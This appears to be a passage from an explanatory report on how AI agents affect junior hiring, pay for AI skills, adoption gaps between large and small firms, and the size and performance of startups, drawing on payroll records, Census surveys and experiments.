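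Average pay can also mislead when hiring changes. Suppose a firm employs 10 juniors at $50,000 and 10 seniors at $100,000, for an average of $75,000. If all the juniors move on and the firm replaces only 8, the average rises to about $78,000 even though nobody has had a raise. The two people it would have hired may be earning less elsewhere, or nothing, but a study of employees' pay would miss that loss because they aren't in the firm's wage records.

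Several other events, including rising interest rates, could explain the fall in hiring. Research summarized by Brookings found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, as interest rates were rising. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for how strongly each occupation usually reacts to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was still about 18 percentage points, and it has kept widening since rates came down. But their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

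Over-hiring by technology companies explains little, because the result is almost the same without technology firms or computer occupations. It also holds after accounting for remote work. But the pandemic explains part of the fall in exposed jobs for young people. These jobs grew 13 points faster than others up to mid-2020 and have since lost about 30 points. About 13 of those points reversed the earlier gain, which was gone by the time ChatGPT appeared, and the remaining 17 came afterwards.

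Education is a more serious problem. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved to 9 points and was barely distinguishable from chance. AI may do the work that universities teach, in which case education is part of how AI affects hiring. Or employers may have had other reasons to hire fewer graduates, such as the pandemic's disruption of their schooling. The payroll data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

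The ADP sample also overstates the change for the country as a whole. By 2024 it showed a gap of 13 points between the most and least exposed fifths of young workers, compared with 2 points in the government's American Community Survey. The true gap in that survey could be zero. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds that employment in highly exposed occupations is fairly stable while the job market as a whole is softening. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the changes they found.

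### Whether the firms that adopt AI cut junior jobs

If AI caused the decline, it should be larger at firms that use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested this in a 2025 paper, using American résumés and job advertisements to compare firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that had not. According to Lichtinger's summary, junior employment fell sharply at adopters relative to non-adopters, while senior employment was largely unaffected.

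Humlum and Vestergaard ran the same kind of test in Denmark and got a different result. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell there too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Those workplaces also hired and lost the same mix of people as other workplaces and had similar wage bills.

The two studies define adoption differently. Research based on job advertisements usually counts a firm as an adopter if it asks applicants for generative AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this captures the use of general tools such as chatbots. An accounting firm whose whole staff uses ChatGPT may never mention it in an advertisement. A firm that does advertise for AI skills may be building AI into its products or reorganizing around it, which could reduce junior hiring much more than a chatbot subscription would. It may also be changing its staff for other reasons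 and using AI as part of the same plan.

The Danish comparison could also understate AI's effect. If adopters and non-adopters both stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to improve, comparing them will not reveal the change. Agents could have a larger effect than the chatbots of 2024, because they can finish the kind of job that a firm might give a new recruit.

### What employers pay for AI skills

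Pay gaps linked to AI skills look much larger in job advertisements than in payrolls. According to Smith (2026), the consulting firm PwC found that jobs asking for AI skills by name pay 62% more. Fortune's *最新研究：AI并没抢走饭碗，但偷走了工资* (2026) also reports a gap in a survey of 1,005 American workers, where active AI users earned $81,526 on average, about 24% more than the $65,645 earned by people who resisted AI.

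Neither figure shows what the skill is worth. Suppose accounting firms pay juniors $60,000 and seniors $120,000, whether or not they have AI skills. If 80% of the advertisements that mention AI are for seniors, and 20% of those that don't, the average advertised salaries are $108,000 and $72,000. Comparing these averages would show a 50% premium for AI skills, although no employer pays extra for them.

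People in well-paid jobs use AI more. Monroe (2025), in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers*, reports that exposure rises with wages, depending on how people use the technology. Digital Applied (2026) cites an Anthropic estimate that workers in the most exposed quarter earn about 47% more than unexposed workers. These workers were already well paid long before they had chatbots. In Denmark, researchers compared the same people's pay before and after they had chatbots and found that the whole premium already existed.

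Advertisements also show what employers offer, not what they end up paying or whether the person they hire has the skill. Advertised pay does tend to move early because it affects new recruits before existing staff, and Indeed Hiring Lab finds that it leads official wage data by about seven months. A real premium for directing agents might therefore appear first in advertisements, but only if researchers separated it from premiums for other AI skills. An employer who asks for "AI skills" may want someone to build models, a different skill that is scarce and well paid.

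PwC's data on job advertisements may show more about how the jobs themselves are changing. According to Edlich and Slok, PwC found that jobs in which AI supports human expertise are growing twice as fast as jobs in which AI lowers the skill required, and that their wages are also growing significantly faster. This matches Autor and Thompson's prediction that pay depends on which tasks automation removes. But the finding is about whole occupations, so it doesn't show whether people who are better at directing AI earn more than others in the same occupation.

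None of these datasets isolates pay for operating agents. ADP records pay but not who uses AI. Apollo's wage data are averages for whole occupations. Job advertisements mention skills but don't measure them. The Danish records come closest because they link each person's AI use to their pay over time, but they cover chatbots and don't measure how well people used them. A proper test would need similar records for agents, a measure of how well each person directs them, and a comparison with colleagues who know the work equally well.

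### Who will learn to check the agents

Fewer junior jobs now could make skilled operators scarcer later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at codified knowledge, which people can learn from books, and less good at tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. Firms used to give juniors routine work that was easy to check, and juniors picked up tacit knowledge on the job. An accountant who knows that a cheque uncashed after six months may point to a false supplier probably learned it while reconciling accounts by hand.

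AI can make training juniors unprofitable even for a firm that values experience. Suppose a junior accountant costs $60,000 in the first year and does routine work worth $50,000, so the firm loses $10,000. Once trained, the accountant brings in $20,000 a year more than their pay for two years and then leaves, which puts the firm $30,000 ahead. If agents can do the routine work for $10,000, the junior's work is worth only that much to the firm, so it loses $50,000 in the first year and ends up $10,000 behind. The trained accountant is as valuable as before, but part of that value goes to the next employer, so each firm would prefer that another firm did the training.

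The payroll data fit this account loosely. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, even after accounting for education. Entry-level employment has grown more slowly where codified knowledge matters more, but that pattern is not statistically clear among occupations with similar shares of graduates.

The shortage would take a long time to appear. Suppose a profession takes in 100 juniors a year, 30 of whom become seniors after six years and then work for 30 years, so it has 900 seniors. If firms cut their intake by a fifth, the number of seniors stays the same for six years. After that, 24 juniors become seniors each year instead of 30, and ten years later there are 840 seniors, or 7% fewer. With demand unchanged and the elasticity of 1.5 from the race between education and technology, that would raise seniors' relative pay by about 5%.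 If firms stopped hiring juniors altogether, the number of seniors would fall to 600 over the same period and their relative pay would rise by about 31%.

Other ways of training could fill the gap. In Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, supplied their own chatbots and trained staff, 28% of workers used chatbots daily, compared with 7% where employers did nothing. Some of that difference may be because employers who invest in training have keener staff. Still, skill with the tool seems fairly easy to spread. Judgment about the work may be harder to teach to people who don't do the work, and the software engineers who handed a whole job to AI learned less from it. But AI can also speed up learning. The support workers who used it performed as well after two months as others did after six months without it.

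Juniors might also learn by checking agents' work from their first day, with a senior looking over their decisions. That would take more of the senior's time, which is already scarce when agents produce more than anyone can review. Whether firms will pay for this training depends partly on how long they expect to need people who can check agents' work. A firm that expects agents to check reconciliations reliably within five years has little reason to start training an accountant who won't be ready for six years.

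## Whether leading firms are pulling away

AI can widen the gaps between firms only if leading firms use it more than others or get more out of it. Statistical agencies measure use every few weeks. The gains are harder to measure, and the best evidence on them is a ten-week experiment on startups.

### Which firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of American businesses with employees whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The table shows the latest figures by business size, which Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged over six surveys.

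| Employees | Share of businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 only among firms with at least 20 employees. Since then, the smallest firms have gained roughly as many percentage points as the largest. The bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI on 19 October because of an executive order, so later figures may not be comparable.

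European firms show the same pattern, with larger gaps. The share of EU businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. In 2024, 41% of large firms, 21% of medium-sized firms and 11% of small firms used AI, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, quoted in Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026*. In Ireland, the respective shares in 2025 were 57.7%, 28.6% and 17.2%, according to the national statistics office, CSO. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that smaller firms lagged in every country studied.

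These figures may exaggerate large firms' lead, because a firm counts as a user if any of its teams uses AI, and large firms have more teams. Suppose every team has a 5% chance of using AI. A firm with one team then has a 5% chance of counting as a user, and a firm with 20 teams has a 64% chance, even though staff at both are equally likely to use AI. Allen (2026) makes a similar point in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* and concludes that adoption rates alone can't show whether AI favours large firms or helps small ones compete.

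Allen also compares three American surveys from late 2025, which found, respectively, that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be roughly right because firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. A gap between large and small firms therefore separates two large groups of workers.

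### From paying for AI to running agents

In September 2026, 55.9% of the payments company Ramp's customers paid for an AI product, a figure that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports as more than half of all businesses. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) explains that the figure covers only Ramp customers, misses free tools, and doesn't show whether anybody uses the products.

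The measured share of firms using AI also depends on how the question is worded. EIG, an American think tank, notes that 10% of firms told the Census Bureau in September 2025 that they used AI to produce goods or services. Two months later the bureau asked about AI in any part of the business, and the share was 17.3%. An accounting firm that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements would count only under the second question.

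Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. In a Census survey analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. In a European survey of small and mid-sized firms, 42% used AI or software that helps manage staff, and most of those described their use as limited and experimental (*EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

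Large organizations seem to be moving ahead in their use of agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people in 97 countries. Among respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among respondents from smaller organizations stayed at 22%. The smaller organizations include firms with several hundred million dollars in revenue, so the survey is weak evidence about shops or small accounting practices.

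This lead has not yet appeared clearly in profits. Thirty-seven percent of respondents attributed some operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its impact significant, and that share was also flat. But the size of this group doesn't show whether its firms are increasing their lead over the rest.

### What executives say has changed

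Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, more than 90% of the executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, defined as sales per employee.

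However, sales per employee can stay flat even when AI helps staff get more done, because competition may pass the benefit to customers through lower prices. Executives could then truthfully report no change.

The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. Those at larger and higher-paying firms expected greater productivity gains, which would widen the gaps between firms, but probably not by much. If one firm sells $200,000 per employee and another $100,000, and AI adds 3% at the first and 1% at the second, the ratio of their sales per employee rises from 2 to 2.04. But executives may be poor at forecasting a technology that changes this fast, and they answered before most of the past year's progress in agents.

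The Census Bureau asked American businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 2.3% said AI had increased employment, 2.0% said it had decreased employment and 95.7% reported no change in the survey that ended in February 2026. Large and small firms gave similar answers.

However, these percentages count firms, not jobs. If one large firm cuts 500 jobs and 100 small firms each hire one person, there are 400 fewer jobs overall. The cuts may also come from the firms that use AI most thoroughly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms using AI in more functions, and investing more in changing their operations, were more likely to report a decrease in employment. After accounting for those two factors, firms whose workers used AI for more tasks were not more likely to report one. The paper also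 finds that firms using AI more broadly report better commercial performance.

### What happened when startups learned where to use AI

An experiment is a better way to find out whether AI causes better performance. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports one with 515 startups in an accelerator, a programme that trains and advises new companies. The experiment tested what the paper calls the mapping problem, the difficulty of discovering where in its work a firm can use AI to create value.

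*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes an experiment in which 515 startups received the same AI tools, computing credits and technical training. *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, a summary of the paper, puts the value of the credits and tools at about $25,000 per startup. Kim, Kim and Koning randomly assigned 255 of the startups to weekly one-hour workshops about companies that had reorganized around AI. One of these companies had automated all eight steps of collecting money from its customers. The other 260 startups attended workshops on general business topics. The table compares the two groups' results after ten weeks.

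| Outcome | Startups that studied the cases, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 44% more (2.7 more) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of winning a paying customer | 18% higher (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less (about $220,000 less) |
| Demand for labour | No change |

If revenue nearly doubles while the wage bill stays the same, the share of revenue paid to staff falls by almost half. The third camp would expect this, but the result is about the startups' demand for workers and doesn't show what anyone earned.

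Revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the top startups in the workshop group earned much more than the top startups in the other group. Average revenue can nearly double this way even if most firms gain nothing. For example, suppose nine startups would earn $1,000 each without the workshops and a tenth would earn $11,000. If the workshops raise the tenth startup's revenue to $29,000 and leave the rest unchanged, average revenue rises from $2,000 to $3,800, which is 1.9 times as much.

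Startups that were already doing well before the workshops did not gain more from them than the rest, and neither did those with technical founders, according to *The Mapping Problem*, a set of AI-assisted notes on the paper. The workshops seem to have widened the spread of results without favouring the firms that started ahead. Some founders may have found a very valuable use of AI by luck, or had a kind of judgment that didn't show in their early sales.

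Kim, Kim and Koning also estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. Compounded over 2.7 uses, that accounts for the whole difference in revenue. The estimate assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by prompting startups to find more uses for AI, but they may also have taught founders about business models. One example in the workshops was a company that automated so much of the service it sold that it could put off raising venture capital. A founder who learned from that example might ask investors for less money, however they used AI.

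The startups reported their own progress each week, and the experiment did not measure the quality of their work. Only about a third had any revenue at the start, so a large percentage gain in revenue may be a small amount of money. The Harvard institute cites a startup that went from nothing to $40,000 during the programme. Ten weeks is also too short to show whether the leading startups stayed ahead. A founder with a few staff can reorganize in days, while a bank or a large accounting firm has managers, regulators and old software to deal with.

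### Better firms adopt first

Outside experiments, anyone comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is likely to attribute to AI strengths that the users already had. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that the firms that used AI most were larger and more productive and paid higher wages. Yotzov and colleagues found the same in their survey.

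Following the same firms over time solves only part of the problem. Suppose one accounting firm earns $150,000 per employee, a figure that has long grown by 4% a year, while another earns $100,000 and grows by 1%. Only the first adopts AI, and it has no effect on either firm. After three years, the ratio between them has still risen by 9%, because the first firm was already growing faster. A study that adjusted only for the original gap would attribute that increase to AI.

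Colajanni found that AI adoption was associated with higher labour productivity in Europe, especially for image recognition and process automation. The method removes lasting differences, but Eurochambres, the European chambers of commerce group that published the study, describes the result as an association, which limits what the findings can show about causes.

McElheran et al. (2025) point out that large established firms benefit from economies of scale and better-developed organization, but face higher adjustment costs than newcomers. In early data on AI, large firms led in use, but fast-growing startups were also especially likely to rely on it. Comparing firms by size alone would mix the advantages of being large and established with the higher adjustment costs.

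### One-person companies and small teams

Groth's software business and Gölles's nine agents suggest that one person can now do work that used to take several. If this were common, business records should show more new companies, with fewer employees in each.

There are some signs that more companies are being started. Allen cites a study by Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas, which found a jump in the formation of AI-related businesses in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Many of those businesses may sell AI products instead of relying on agents to do their own work. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* found that between 1.2% and 1.7% of the small businesses that appeared in its data from 2019 to 2023 paid for an AI tool in their first month. The share was substantially higher for businesses that started later. But paying for an AI tool is very different from running a company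 with agents, and the figures don't show whether AI caused anyone to start a business.

The Census survey of AI use can't settle the question either, because it covers only businesses with employees. It leaves out, for example, a consultant who uses ten agents and has no payroll.

There is better evidence that new companies built around AI have smaller teams. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared investor-backed American startups that have AI at the core of their business with others of the same age and industry. The AI-native firms were 25% smaller, and engineers made up a 13% larger share of their staff. The shares of entry-level workers and managers were each about 15% smaller.

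These figures imply that an AI-native firm has about 36% fewer entry-level workers than a comparable startup, and about 15% fewer engineers, even though engineers make up a larger share of its staff. Investors valued the two kinds of firm about equally, so the AI-native firms had a valuation per employee about a third higher. But a valuation reflects what investors hope a firm will earn, and many investors have been enthusiastic about AI. Kim and Koning also find that much of the difference comes from building AI into the product a firm sells, which may have little to do with how well its staff direct agents.

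A team that is a quarter smaller is still far from a one-person company. Small firms also need customers, and there are no more customers than before. Agents helped developers publish many more apps, but total use of new apps did not grow.

Firms can also use AI to replace freelancers, who are not on their payroll. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) studied businesses that buy labour through online marketplaces. The businesses most exposed to AI replaced each $1 of that labour with $0.03 of spending on AI, though this figure may leave out the time staff spent giving instructions and checking results. The paper notes that total demand for labour could still rise, for example if firms need more people to set up and maintain AI systems. Surveys that ask executives whether AI has changed employment at their firms could miss the replacement of freelancers, because freelancers are not employees.

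### Sales and pay across firms

It is too early to tell whether AI has made sales more concentrated. Autor and colleagues used the US Economic Census, which last covered 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and will next cover 2027. Agents can't have caused a rise in concentration before 2022, and a rise between 2022 and 2027 could also reflect inflation, interest rates and the boom in AI companies' own sales.

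The evidence on pay gaps between firms is also weak. Firms that use AI pay more than those that don't, but firms that already paid more were more likely to adopt it. In Denmark, workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had similar wage bills to other workplaces.

A widening gap in average pay between firms wouldn't necessarily mean leading firms had started paying more for the same skills, because a firm's average also rises when it stops replacing juniors who leave. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow people who move between firms, as Song and colleagues did for earlier decades. They would need several years of records from after agents became common.

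### Skill, management or money for computing

Some firms could get better results than others from the same AI agents because their staff direct the agents better, they have reorganized their work, or they can afford more computing. The startup experiment provides the clearest evidence for reorganization, because all the firms received the same credits and technical training, but those that also learned how other companies had reorganized earned more.

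Skill and money may still matter, since the experiment did not vary either of them. Skill and management are also hard to separate in a small startup, where the founder often both runs the firm and directs the agents. For example, deciding that agents should handle every step of collecting payments is a management decision, but it takes skill to specify what each step must achieve.

Managers may also hold their firms back by choosing not to delegate work to AI. *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* describes a study by Colaiacovo and Koning of 199 startup founders, whose delegation to AI depended on their willingness to hand work over as well as on what they believed AI could do. Among larger organizations, Tinkoff and colleagues find that those where AI has the largest effect on profit redesign their workflows instead of adding AI to existing ones. But well-managed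 firms might redesign their workflows and also earn more for other reasons.

Money matters more when firms run many agents. About 20% of respondents in the McKinsey survey said operating costs had limited their use of AI. A ten-person accounting firm would have to spend at least $1.5 million a year to match the median OpenAI researcher's use of computing. Most accounting work probably needs much less, but if results keep improving with more computing, large firms will have an advantage that staff training can't remove.

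Agents could also bring back the advantage that Bessen attributes to proprietary software. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organization had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. If a leading accounting firm builds software around its own client records, rivals can't buy the same system. But agents make it cheaper for a small firm to build software it could never have commissioned before. The survey doesn't report which firms gained more from building their own.

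An experiment could separate the three causes by randomly giving some established firms computing credits, training staff at others to direct agents, and helping a third group reorganize, then recording sales and pay for several years. Without an experiment, researchers could compare people's output before and after they change jobs. Suppose an accountant completes 16 reconciliations a day with agents at a leading firm, then moves to one where similar colleagues complete 10. If the accountant still completes 16 after settling in, the difference came from personal skill. If output falls to 10, the difference came from the first firm's workflow, data or computing budget. Few people have directed agents long enough to have taken the skill to a second employer, so researchers will probably have to wait several years for enough of these moves.
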